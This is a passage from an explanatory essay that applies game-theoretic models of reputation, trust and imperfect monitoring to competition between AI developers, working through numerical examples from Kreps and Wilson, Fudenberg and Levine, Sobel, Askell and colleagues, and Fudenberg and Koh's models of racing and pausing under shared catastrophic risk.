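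Schmidt found that the guarantee still holds in games where the committed action reduces the rival to the worst payoff that anyone can force on it. The chain store's price war does this to a challenger, which cannot be punished any further and so loses nothing by staying out. A reputation for toughness can therefore work even against a long-lived rival, as long as the tough player is much more patient. Restraint leaves the rival better off than that minimum, so the rival still has something to lose. In a prisoner's dilemma, the theorem covers only a player committed to racing, and guarantees that player only the payoff from mutual racing.

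The results are weaker still when both sides are equally patient. Wolitzky describes a game, analysed by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas in 1997, in which both players earn 1 if they both choose a certain action and 0 otherwise. Each might be committed to that action, and neither has any reason to want another. Yet if the chance of commitment is small and both are patient, there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing. Patience lets one player demonstrate its intentions for longer, but also leads the other to demand more evidence before responding.

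A more elaborate committed type can restore the guarantee. In a 1997 model by Robert Evans and Thomas, this type rewards the desired response but punishes each departure from it for longer than the last. A sufficiently patient opponent eventually complies, provided it sees some chance of facing a player who follows this particular rule. Mailath and Samuelson doubt that such complicated types are as natural an assumption as a store that likes to fight.

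### An adviser who saves up credibility

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) lets the stakes vary from round to round, unlike the models so far. A client has to act on reports from an adviser, who is either a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy tells the truth on minor matters to stay credible, then lies when the gain from being believed exceeds the value of remaining trusted. The adviser loses all credibility once the client discovers the lie.

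For example, suppose a believed lie is worth 1 to the enemy on each of nine small questions and 20 on the tenth, while telling the truth earns it nothing. With a discount factor of 0.90, the tenth lie is worth about 7.7 to the enemy at the start, so it answers the first nine questions honestly. A client who was 70% sure at the start that the adviser was a friend is still 70% sure after nine honest answers, since an enemy would have given them too. If good advice would help the client as much as bad advice would hurt, the client follows the tenth answer as well.

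A lab's record of delaying minor products is similarly weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive system.

In Sobel's model the betrayal happens once, but betrayals can recur if the audience has a short memory. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which customers see only the last few rounds. Their trust rises gradually after each betrayal, and an opportunist betrays them again as soon as the rounds they can see contain no betrayal.

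### How much trust labs need

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies will cooperate on safety once each is confident enough that the others will too. Cooperation here means continuing to invest an acceptable amount in safety while still competing in other ways.

In a trust dilemma, being careful has the higher expected payoff for a company when the probability that its rival will be careful is above a threshold. That threshold is what the company loses by being careful when its rival is not, divided by the sum of that loss and what it gains by being careful when its rival is careful too. The same comparison of expected payoffs gave a threshold of two thirds for the RAND game with c at 3.

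Askell and colleagues list four changes in payoffs that make cooperation easier, apart from trust itself. In the RAND game, each of the following would lower the threshold from two thirds to one half:

- mutual restraint earns 7 instead of 6
- restraint that the rival does not return earns 2 instead of 1
- racing against a restrained rival earns 4 instead of 5
- mutual racing earns 2 instead of 3

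A company doesn't have to rely on its reputation alone, because laws and markets can reduce how much its rivals need to trust it. Product liability, for instance, could reduce what a rival gains by racing against a careful company.

When companies move in turn, a company needs to know how its own conduct will affect its rival's. If the rival in RAND's original prisoner's dilemma matches a company's choice with probability r and does the opposite otherwise, restraint earns 3 + 3r on average and racing earns 7 − 2r. Restraint is therefore better if r is above 0.8.

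Askell and colleagues also expect trust to reinforce itself, because a company that sees another trust it more should trust that company more in return. Distrust should spread in the same way. They conclude that transparency about intentions and actions can help companies reach the threshold. But a company gives up nothing by announcing trust, so an announcement would reveal less than a sacrifice such as slowing down first. Askell and colleagues concede that their two-way choice is too simple, since companies can cooperate to different degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, or disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. They also note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single encounter, leaving less reason to build trust.

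### Where committed types come from

Most of the formal results above depend on a player who acts the same way whatever the reward. Critics object that modellers simply assume such players exist, and that the modellers' choice of type largely determines the result. Kreps and Wilson had suspected the latter, and in 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version of it. Wolitzky explains that a modeller can pick any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the stage game, and make them achievable in a long enough game by adding a small probability of the right committed types.

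Mailath and Samuelson mention two common defences. Sometimes a particular type is natural in the setting, as when challengers worry that a store is irrationally determined to fight. Otherwise, an audience with no clear idea what to expect may assign some probability to many types, including the one that matters. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee requires only this second assumption, because it holds whatever other types are possible.

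Cooperation can also arise in a finite game without committed types. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make it possible. AI developers hardly know how many rounds their race will have, so they could sustain restraint without anyone believing that any lab is incorruptible. But neither side needs to learn anything about the other's character to cooperate this way.

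*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) also models learning, but without committed types. A long-lived seller meets a series of buyers, each of whom decides whether to trust it. If a buyer does, the seller earns 1 by betraying that trust and 1 − θ by honouring it. Every type of seller is tempted to betray, and types differ only in the size of that temptation, θ, which buyers cannot see.

Suppose the seller is an AI lab, and clients trust it only if it is at least 80% likely to be careful. Its temptation to be careless is either 0.2 or 0.6. If clients knew which, a patient lab could earn at most 0.8 per round in equilibrium with the small temptation and 0.4 with the large one. When clients are unsure, the more tempted lab can earn up to about 0.50, because they sometimes mistake it for the less tempted one, which still earns at most 0.8. These maximum payoffs don't depend on how likely clients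 think each type is, as long as they consider both possible.

In the equilibria of Pei's model that are best for the labs, the least tempted type is careful at least 80% of the time in the long run, and the most tempted type at most 80%. Any type in between is careful exactly 80% of the time. Even the least tempted type may sometimes betray its clients, so a trustworthy lab need not have a spotless record.

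In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a more tempted lab always cuts corners when clients are almost sure it is the least tempted type. It can then rebuild its reputation by being careful again, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model a single concession reveals weakness for good. Recovery is possible because each betrayal harms one client by a fixed amount and another client then arrives. If a betrayal caused a catastrophe, the lab might have no later clients to rebuild trust with.

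Pei acknowledges that his approach cannot rule out equilibria in which nobody ever trusts the seller. Committed types don't solve this problem either when the buyer moves first, because a buyer who refuses to trust a seller never sees how it would have behaved, and later buyers learn nothing from the refusal. Fudenberg and Levine also note that their guarantee needs modifying when players don't move simultaneously. A new lab could therefore be willing to act with restraint and never get the chance to prove it.

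## When each developer doubts that its rival would ever stop

A reputation for toughness can also harm its owner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add types like those in Kreps and Wilson's model to an AI race between two firms. If each firm fears strongly enough that the other would never stop, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop.

### Two firms and a shared danger

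The firms start with equally advanced technology and develop at the same constant speed until they stop. A firm that has stopped cannot start again, but it keeps earning money from the technology it has built. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development creates a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. It is as if a disaster would occur at some unknown level of technology, and every level already reached had proved safe.

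The race has a ceiling at the level of technology where the hazard first equals the rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it continued while its rival stood still. If those profits would grow 10% a year and the hazard rises from 2% a year as the technology advances, the ceiling is where the hazard reaches 10%.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the ceiling. A firm racing alone past that point would want to stop, because the danger would outweigh the growth in its profits. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop at once, so stopping is better than continuing.

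Competition still lengthens the race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms divide a market, and a parameter sets how much a technological lead increases a firm's share. If a lead doesn't affect shares, both firms stop after about 1.0 units of time. When the parameter is 1, the upper limit on when they stop rises to about 3.5. The lower limit, which is when a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything, rises only to about 1.9. Between these limits, the firms may stop at different times but never together, because if one were about to stop, the other would gain by continuing a little longer.

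### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing can't be sure its rival is still advancing. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped first loses profits to an advancing rival and still faces the danger of disaster.

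To calculate what this does, they assume that a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The discount rate is r. The hazard, λ, is constant and greater than α, so the firms have already reached the ceiling and each wants to stop if the other will. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium if news arrives no faster than this:

ω = rα ÷ (λ − α + β)

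Suppose r is 0.10 a year, α is 0.10, β is 0.05 and λ is 0.15. The formula then gives a rate of 0.10 a year, or an average delay of ten years. If news is slower than that, two firms may race until disaster even though each knows the other would like to stop. In another equilibrium, they both stop immediately. If news is faster, the race ends in every equilibrium, though perhaps late because each firm would rather stop second. When news is fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

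Outsiders would take well under ten years to notice that a leading lab had halted development, so with these numbers, a delay in noticing would not lead to ruin on its own.

### Adding doubt about the rival

Each firm is also unsure of its rival's type. A firm may be opportunistic, with the payoffs above, or committed to racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh call these types "rational" and "crazy". Trust, p, is the probability that each firm assigns to its rival being opportunistic, so a firm's reputation for toughness is 1 − p.

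If profits start at 1 a year, the example gives an opportunistic firm the following payoffs.

| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop now** | 10 | 3.33 |
| **Race for ever** | 6.67 | 5 |

When both firms stop, each earns 1 a year for ever, which is worth 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10. When both race, profits grow by 0.10 − 0.05 a year, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as discounting does, so each firm's payoff is 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.15 − 0.05), or 5. If one firm stops and the other never does, the hazard remains the same. The profits of the firm that stops shrink by 0.05 a year, so its payoff is 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05), or 3.33. The firm that keeps racing gets 1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.15 − 0.10), or 6.67.

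This is a trust dilemma. Suppose a firm expects an opportunistic rival to stop now. Compared with racing forever, stopping gains the firm 3.33 against an opportunistic rival and loses it 1.67 against a committed one. Stopping is therefore better if the firm's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the rival being opportunistic, is at least one third.

But the firm has another option, which is to race until it hears that its rival has stopped, and then stop too. Against a committed racer, this earns 5, the same as racing for ever. Against an opportunistic rival that stops now, it earns:

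(r + ω) ÷ (r × (ω + r + λ − α))

If news takes a year on average, so that ω is 1, the result is 9.57. Waiting for confirmation then loses the firm only 0.43 if the rival is opportunistic, and saves it 1.67 if the rival is committed. A firm therefore needs trust of at least 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.43), or about 0.79, to stop at once.

A firm that does not expect its rival to stop unprompted could still stop first, in the hope that an opportunistic rival will follow once it learns of this. At ω = 1, stopping first is worth 8.46 if the rival is opportunistic and 3.33 if it is committed, compared with 5 from racing. Stopping first is therefore better than racing if trust is above 0.325. The firms can end the race by stopping together or by one following the other, and these routes require different amounts of trust.

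### Three zones of trust

Stopping together requires less trust than stopping first if news is slow enough. With an average delay of five years (ω = 0.20), the thresholds are about 0.54 for stopping together and 0.625 for stopping first, which divide trust into three zones.

**If trust is below 0.54, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium.** An opportunistic firm that has heard nothing doesn't know whether its rival is committed, opportunistic and still racing, or opportunistic and already stopped. If the rival is committed, waiting for news is worth 1.67 more than stopping. Fudenberg and Koh weight the other two cases by their probability and find that stopping is worth at most 1.43 more than waiting. When trust is below 0.54, the expected loss from stopping is therefore larger than the expected gain. Neither firm stops first, so neither ever hears of a stop it could follow. If trust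 is 0.50 and correct, one race in four is between two opportunistic firms, which race until disaster and expect to earn 5 each when they could have earned 10.

**Between 0.54 and 0.625, stopping and racing are both possible.** If each firm expects an opportunistic rival to stop now, stopping is its best choice. If each expects its rival to race until it hears news, neither is willing to stop first. Stopping therefore requires each firm to expect the other to stop, as well as to trust its character.

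**Two opportunistic firms are unlikely to race for ever if trust is far enough above 0.625.** Fudenberg and Koh put the chance that both do so at no more than (threshold odds ÷ actual odds)², where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p) and p is the level of trust. The threshold odds are 0.625 ÷ 0.375, or about 1.67. With trust at 0.80, the odds are 4 and the limit is about 17%. With trust at 0.90, the odds are 9 and the limit is about 3%.

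The square arises because the race continues for ever only if both firms hold out. Suppose the probability that one opportunistic firm never stops first is above the ratio of the two odds. Even after a long silence, its rival would think it likely enough that this firm is opportunistic and would follow a stop, so the rival would stop first and the race would end. For the race to have any chance of continuing for ever, each firm's probability of holding out must be no higher than that ratio, so the probability that both hold out is no higher than the square of the ratio.

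These limits apply to races between two opportunistic firms. If either firm is committed, the danger continues whatever the other does.

### Why faster news can first do harm

Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because an opportunistic rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, so each firm is more tempted to let the other stop alone. In the example, the two effects change the thresholds as follows.

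| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at trust of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.40 | No amount is enough | Stopping together or racing |
| 10 years | 0.45 | No amount is enough | Stopping together or racing |
| 5 years | 0.54 | 0.625 | Racing only |
| 2 years | 0.68 | 0.40 | One firm can stop first |
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.325 | One firm can stop first |
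| 1 month | 0.98 | 0.26 | One firm can stop first |

At trust of 0.50, the firms can stop together if the average delay is at least about 6.7 years. If the delay is between 3.3 and 6.7 years, they are certain to race, because they know too little about each other for either to stop first, and news arrives fast enough that each prefers to wait for proof. If the delay is below 3.3 years, a firm is willing to stop first, so it is no longer certain that they will race for ever.

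When the delay is shorter than about 4.2 years, stopping together requires more trust than stopping first, and the middle zone disappears. For instance, at trust of 0.50 and a delay of one year, the firms cannot stop together, because each would wait for the other. They can still avoid ruin if one stops and the other follows.

When news is very slow, the trust needed for stopping together settles at 0.40. Comparing stopping with racing for ever gave a threshold of only one third, but a firm can also delay its own stop slightly, and it takes more trust to remove that temptation. Even with instant news, stopping first requires trust of at least 0.25. The danger of certain ruin is therefore greatest with a delay of about 4.2 years, when firms need trust of 0.56 to escape it.

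Fudenberg and Koh show the same reversal with a much more dangerous technology. They set the hazard at 1, α at 0.50 and β at 0.25, and the odds that a rival is opportunistic at only 0.09, which means trust of about 8%. As news gets faster, stopping together becomes impossible at ω = 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only at ω = 1.79. If these are yearly rates, average news delays between about seven months and 2.3 years are harmful. Better monitoring could plausibly leave real firms in that range, whereas in the milder example they would probably be past it already.

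A higher hazard also reduces the trust that firms need in order to stop. If the hazard in the milder example doubles to 0.30 and news takes a year, the threshold for stopping first falls from 0.325 to about 0.12, and the threshold for stopping together falls from 0.79 to about 0.29. The higher hazard makes racing worth less, so a firm risks less by giving a rival it doubts the chance to follow. This effect depends on both firms knowing the hazard and agreeing on it.

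### Why a name for toughness backfires

In the chain-store game, a reputation for toughness is valuable because the best response to a tough incumbent is to stay away. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, the best response to a tough rival is to race too, which earns 5 instead of 3.33. An opportunistic firm with a reputation for toughness therefore faces a rival that races, and earns 5 instead of the 10 it would get from mutual restraint. Even with instant news, both firms race forever if each thinks the other is more than 75% likely to be committed to racing.

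Prolonged fighting also has opposite effects in the two models. When Kreps and Wilson let both sides be tough, a player that keeps fighting looks tougher, and its weak opponent eventually gives in. In the AI race, if opportunistic firms would sometimes stop first, the longer a rival keeps racing, the more committed it looks and the less a firm can expect to gain by stopping first. If trust falls too far, neither firm has any reason to stop first, and the war of attrition never ends. An opportunistic firm thus gains nothing by imitating a committed racer, since doing so would discourage its rival from stopping.

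Such a firm would like its rival to know its type, but it can prove this only by stopping for good. It cannot build trust first with a smaller sacrifice, such as delaying one product, and there is no later round in which it could use a good record. The model therefore shows how a given level of trust affects a race, but not how a developer could earn more trust.

The result also applies only beyond the ceiling. While the hazard is below the growth in a firm's own profits, its rival would race regardless of what it believed, so a reputation for toughness would make no difference.

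### The same rivalry without doubt about types

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, provides a benchmark without this doubt. In the model, firms can pause and resume at any time, and safety advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, so a pause does not remove the risk until safety catches up.

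Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level and have reached the safety line advance along it together, at no risk. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait.

What happens depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety line worth the same as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. The model has three regions:

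- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium based only on current capabilities and safety keeps two level firms on the safety line for ever.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The first cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. The second is the growth one firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety while its rival races. With α at 0.10, β at 0.05 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.05. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, and patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises as capabilities move further ahead of safety. But if safety starts very far behind, the leader races for ever even in the pacing pattern, because waiting would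 take too long.

A constant hazard of 0.15 is well inside the region where mutual racing is not an equilibrium. The hazard is always in this region in the trust model, which assumes that it exceeds α. Yet the firms in *Racing to Ruin* race in every equilibrium when the delay is one year and trust is below 0.325. Doubt about types explains much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the models also make different assumptions about pauses and safety research.

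Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In a variant of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal model becomes visible, and starts to generate profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm can therefore accelerate in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and begins to race. Pacing is impossible with any lag if the effective hazard is in the lowest region, and possible with any lag if it is in the highest. In between, provided that the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, pacing is possible only if the lag is below a maximum.

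That maximum is sensitive to the hazard. With r at 0.10 and the other numbers as above, it is about 2.9 years at a constant hazard of 0.03 and about 11.3 years at 0.04. At 0.026, just above the first cutoff, it is little more than six months.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedding an outside evaluator, such as METR, to monitor a firm's research before deployment. In their model, earlier information never makes pacing harder. Hidden progress threatens an equilibrium in which a firm that sees its rival accelerate can race in response. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that has stopped can no longer punish a rival that continues, so the rival is free to wait for proof. An evaluator could therefore affect a reversible slowdown differently from a permanent halt.

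### What both models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh have not yet solved the trust model with reversible stops. They expect that threats to resume development could either support an earlier halt or sustain a race beyond the ceiling. Reversibility could also limit what a firm loses by stopping first, since it could resume if it saw that its rival had not followed.

The trust results also assume that a halt ends the danger. If existing systems remained dangerous, the size of the hazard would matter less than how fast it grows with further development. Fudenberg and Koh show that raising the hazard equally at every stage of development could then prolong the race instead of making restraint easier, because firms already likely to lose everything have less to protect. They also conjecture that if each active firm added to the hazard, one firm's exit could encourage the other to continue by making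 the race safer.

In both models, firms earn a stream of profits rather than a final prize, and a firm that falls behind still earns something. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead combines shared danger with a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. Under some conditions, its firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Roussel and colleagues include a further outcome, in which a rival wins but the loser remains safe. A state that feared a rival's victory more than disaster would need a different calculation from the one above.

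The firms in both papers care only about their own profits, so a disaster matters to them only through its effect on those profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Neither paper gives staff, customers or governments a part in the game, so a firm cannot gain their support by showing restraint or lose it by racing.

Real developers may also respond to their position in the race in ways that profits alone do not explain. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reacted to whether they were ahead or behind and to what their opponent had done. Once the researchers accounted for these reactions, participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices. *Racing to Ruin* cannot include the effect of trailing, because its firms start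 even and advance at the same speed until one stops.

Finally, both models assume that the firms agree about the hazard. If they disagree, a rational developer can behave like a committed racer. In the example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.08 instead of 0.15 would keep developing whatever its rival did, because its own profits would grow by 0.10. The rival might then correctly predict that the firm won't stop but misjudge its motives, and evidence about the danger could do more to stop the race than evidence about the firm's character.

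## When conduct is hidden and warnings are doubted

In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped can arrive late but is never wrong. Outsiders who want to know how carefully a lab works have less reliable information. They may see an incident after release or a system card (the lab's own report on a model's tests and risks), but rarely the safety work itself. Incidents also depend partly on luck, so a careless lab can go a long time without one and a careful lab can still have one. Secret research leaves even fewer traces. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research is harder to detect than its historical counterparts because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

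### Learning from results

In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended their guarantee for patient players to audiences that see only outcomes, which depend partly on chance. If an observer with enough outcomes could work out how the player had been acting, a very patient player can expect nearly the most it could earn by publicly committing to any strategy.

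*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) contains an example with the same payoffs as the lab that, when a client relies on it, earns 2 by testing thoroughly and 3 by cutting corners. Here a client relies on the lab if the chance of thorough testing is at least one half. Suppose clients see only whether each round passes without an incident, which happens 90% of the time after thorough testing and 60% of the time after cutting corners.

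If clients know that the lab is an opportunist, it can earn an average of at most 1.67 per round, however patient it is. Cutting corners gains it 1 but raises the chance of an incident by 0.3, so the lab will test only if each incident reduces its future earnings by at least 1/0.3, or 3.33. A lab that tests still has incidents 10% of the time, and these losses lower its average from 2 to at most 1.67.

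If clients see some chance that the lab is committed to thorough testing, a patient enough lab earns nearly 2 or more in every equilibrium, because clients who see its results gradually come to expect it to test thoroughly. If clients expect opportunists always to cut corners, a clean round multiplies the odds that the lab is committed by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and an incident multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With average luck, a lab that always tests needs about 13 rounds to raise clients' belief that it is committed from 0.05 to 0.5, whereas one round would be enough if they could watch the testing.

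The best reputation for the lab is for testing thoroughly slightly more than half the time, rather than every time, because clients need only a 50% chance of thorough testing. A lab with that reputation could earn nearly 2.5 per round.

The guarantee disappears if the evidence looks the same whatever the lab does. A system card that would read the same if the testing had been superficial leaves the odds unchanged, and publishing more such cards wouldn't help. Outside testers can supply evidence that depends on the lab's conduct, but they don't test for every risk. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that outside organisations examined biological and cyber risks for the system card of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but none examined the model's capacity for AI self-improvement.

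### Why the reputation wears away

A reputation built on noisy evidence can benefit its holder greatly and still not last. Cripps and colleagues prove that clients will almost surely learn an opportunist's type eventually, unless the conduct it is known for would be an equilibrium in a single round.

The reasoning is simplest when the lab's behaviour depends only on its current reputation. Suppose clients were certain that an opportunist would test as thoroughly as a committed lab. Neither a clean round nor an incident would then change their belief about the lab's type, so an opportunist would gain nothing by testing and would cut corners. In equilibrium, it must therefore cut corners at least some of the time. It then has incidents more often than a committed lab would, and over enough rounds the difference reveals its type.

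Clients who are nearly certain that the lab is committed also react little to bad news. If they are 99% sure, an incident lowers their belief only to about 96%, even if they expect every opportunist to cut corners. A single lapse therefore does almost no damage to the lab's reputation, but the damage accumulates with repeated lapses. If clients could see the testing itself, one lapse would expose the lab immediately, and fear of exposure could preserve its reputation for ever.

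This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine, who fix the clients' prior, consider ever more patient labs, and count earnings from the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues fix both the prior and the lab's patience, and look at the distant future, when the clients' belief has become too low to motivate that lab. Early clients can therefore get better treatment than later ones. A government that starts paying attention to a lab halfway through its history may not know whether it is seeing the early period or the later one.

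The result also has different implications depending on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and it could be either. In a prisoner's dilemma, a reputation for restraint based on noisy evidence should eventually disappear, because mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of a single round. The reputation can last in a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint is such an equilibrium. A reputation for racing can last in both games. Cripps and colleagues give conditions under which their result also holds against a long-lived opponent, such as a rival lab. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), a follow-up, extends the result to opponents who keep their beliefs private, as an intelligence agency would.

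More accurate evaluations can delay this loss, but they don't prevent it as long as careful and careless labs can both produce any given result. To prevent it, an evaluator would have to be certain to catch every lapse.

### When a lab can change without anyone noticing

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing doubt about types. In a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson, a new owner of unknown type occasionally takes over a firm without customers knowing, which renews their doubt. Only a competent firm can choose to work hard, and it does so to show that it isn't inept. The two economists had already expressed this idea in the title of *Your reputation is who you're not, not who you'd like to be* (1998).

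Suppose that competent labs always test, inept ones never do, and clients initially think each type equally likely. If types never change, 20 clean rounds raise clients' belief that the lab is competent to 0.9997, and an incident would then lower it only to 0.9988, so the lab could become careless with little damage to its reputation.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance each round that new managers take over, and that they are equally likely to be competent or inept. The belief that the managers are competent then levels off at about 0.93, however long the clean record, and an incident would lower it to about 0.75. The lab therefore always has some reputation to lose, and it can rebuild its reputation after an incident.

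This works only if a lab's managers change rarely. If they changed every round, observers could learn nothing about the present managers from the lab's record. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* shows that with rare changes, a patient player's guarantee can hold throughout the game, not just at the start.

AI labs can change in similar ways when investors gain influence or safety researchers leave, whereas changes of government usually happen in public. In this model, requiring labs to announce such changes could weaken their reason to be careful between announcements, because clients would doubt a lab after each announcement and then grow complacent until the next.

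### When each client sees only part of the record

The discussion so far has assumed that every client sees all earlier results. In practice, a company buying access to a model may know how the lab treated a few other customers and little else. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) studies a market in which each buyer sees whether each earlier buyer trusted the seller, but sees the seller's conduct in only a limited number of rounds.

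In his example, a trusted seller earns 2 from high quality and 3 from low quality, while a distrusted seller earns −1 from high quality and 0 from low quality. Suppose each buyer sees the seller's conduct only from the previous round. In one equilibrium, buyers start out distrustful. After low quality, the next buyer never trusts the seller. After high quality, the next buyer trusts the seller with a small probability, and once one buyer has trusted it, later buyers do too.

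That probability has to be just large enough to make the seller willing to supply high quality. It can be smaller for a more patient seller, who puts more weight on the long period of trust that could follow. It is roughly 5.6% per round with a discount factor of 0.90 and about 0.5% with a discount factor of 0.99. A lab that always tested thoroughly would wait about 18 rounds for trust in the first case and about 200 in the second. In both cases, its losses while waiting would cancel out the value of being trusted later.

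Patience helps the lab in Fudenberg and Levine's model, but here it makes the lab's audience slower to trust it. Trust arrives late instead of wearing away as it did in the previous results. Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, not that a market will end up in one. He suggests that they could help explain why buyers in some developing countries persistently distrust sellers of malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder.

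Inspecting a small, random share of current products and certifying the good ones rules out these equilibria, provided the seller can't forge a certificate or attach it to a bad product. A buyer who sees a certificate knows that this product is good, and others can learn from that buyer's choice even if they never see the certificate. Letting each buyer see a larger but still limited number of the seller's past rounds doesn't rule out these equilibria.

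Telling buyers only which inspected products were bad doesn't restore the guarantee. If inspectors check 2% of releases and expose every bad one they find, the absence of a complaint multiplies the odds that a release was thoroughly tested by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends whistleblowing for finding secret projects, and it has the same limit. Whistleblowers can expose a careless lab, but their silence does little to show that a lab is careful. A careful lab would gain more from an evaluator with enough access to certify that it had tested thoroughly.

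### When the right act looks like the wrong one

Concern for its reputation sometimes makes a player behave worse. In 2003 the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described a mechanic who can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine, while the motorist cannot. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, and a bad one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did, but not whether the cars needed them. Replacing a broken engine therefore makes a good mechanic look bad, so he is tempted to do a tune-up instead. Motorists foresee this and stay away.

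An AI lab's warning can look like manipulation, or like an excuse for a product that doesn't work. Suppose 20% of new systems are dangerous and only the lab can tell which. A series of clients each decide whether to follow the lab's judgement. A client gains 1 from a correct judgement, loses 1 from a false alarm and loses 9 from a missed danger. An honest lab shares these payoffs, while a manipulative one always raises the alarm. Clients never find out whether earlier alarms were justified.

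If honest labs told the truth, clients would follow a lab's judgement unless they thought the lab more than 62.5% likely to be manipulative. But once their suspicion is above 25%, one more alarm would push it past 62.5% and end the lab's influence. A patient honest lab (in this example, one with a discount factor above about 0.91) would therefore keep quiet about a real danger, and its silence would prove that it wasn't manipulative. Clients can foresee this, so they stop listening once their suspicion passes 25%. The same reasoning then lowers the limit to about 6%, then to about 1%, and so on. If clients start out thinking a lab 10% likely to be manipulative, even an honest lab has no influence.

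Pei points out that models of this kind, including the one in *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002), rely on the audience being able to refuse to take part and then learning nothing about the player's current conduct. But outsiders can often see whether a lab pauses, even if they ignore its advice. A lab that carries on with its next safe system shows that it doesn't always raise the alarm, and clients can start listening again. The trap therefore fits confidential warnings better than public pauses. The trap also requires the lab to survive the dangers it conceals. If the danger were catastrophic, an honest lab would have no future reputation to protect by staying silent.

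An outside evaluator who could check each alarm would remove the trap. Dangerous systems are equally common at both types of lab, so a confirmed alarm would leave the suspicion at 10%, and a false one would expose the manipulator.

### Warnings that benefit the lab that gives them

Such suspicion is common. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that the two labs repeated their warnings around the time that both announced preliminary filings for stock-market listings. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has made a similar argument. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts the cigarette makers of the 1950s, which responded to evidence of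 harm by calling for more research, with AI companies, which he argues flood the debate with possible future risks.

If labs would issue the same warnings whether or not they had found a danger, the types pool and the warnings are not evidence for or against the danger. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. It adds that researchers with no corporate incentives gave similar warnings years before these companies existed. An audience that distrusts the labs can still learn from people who gain nothing by warning them.

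A lab that warns of danger can have both a commercial motive and real evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab shares evidence selectively to make a warning seem more severe, its rival may stop trusting shared evidence.

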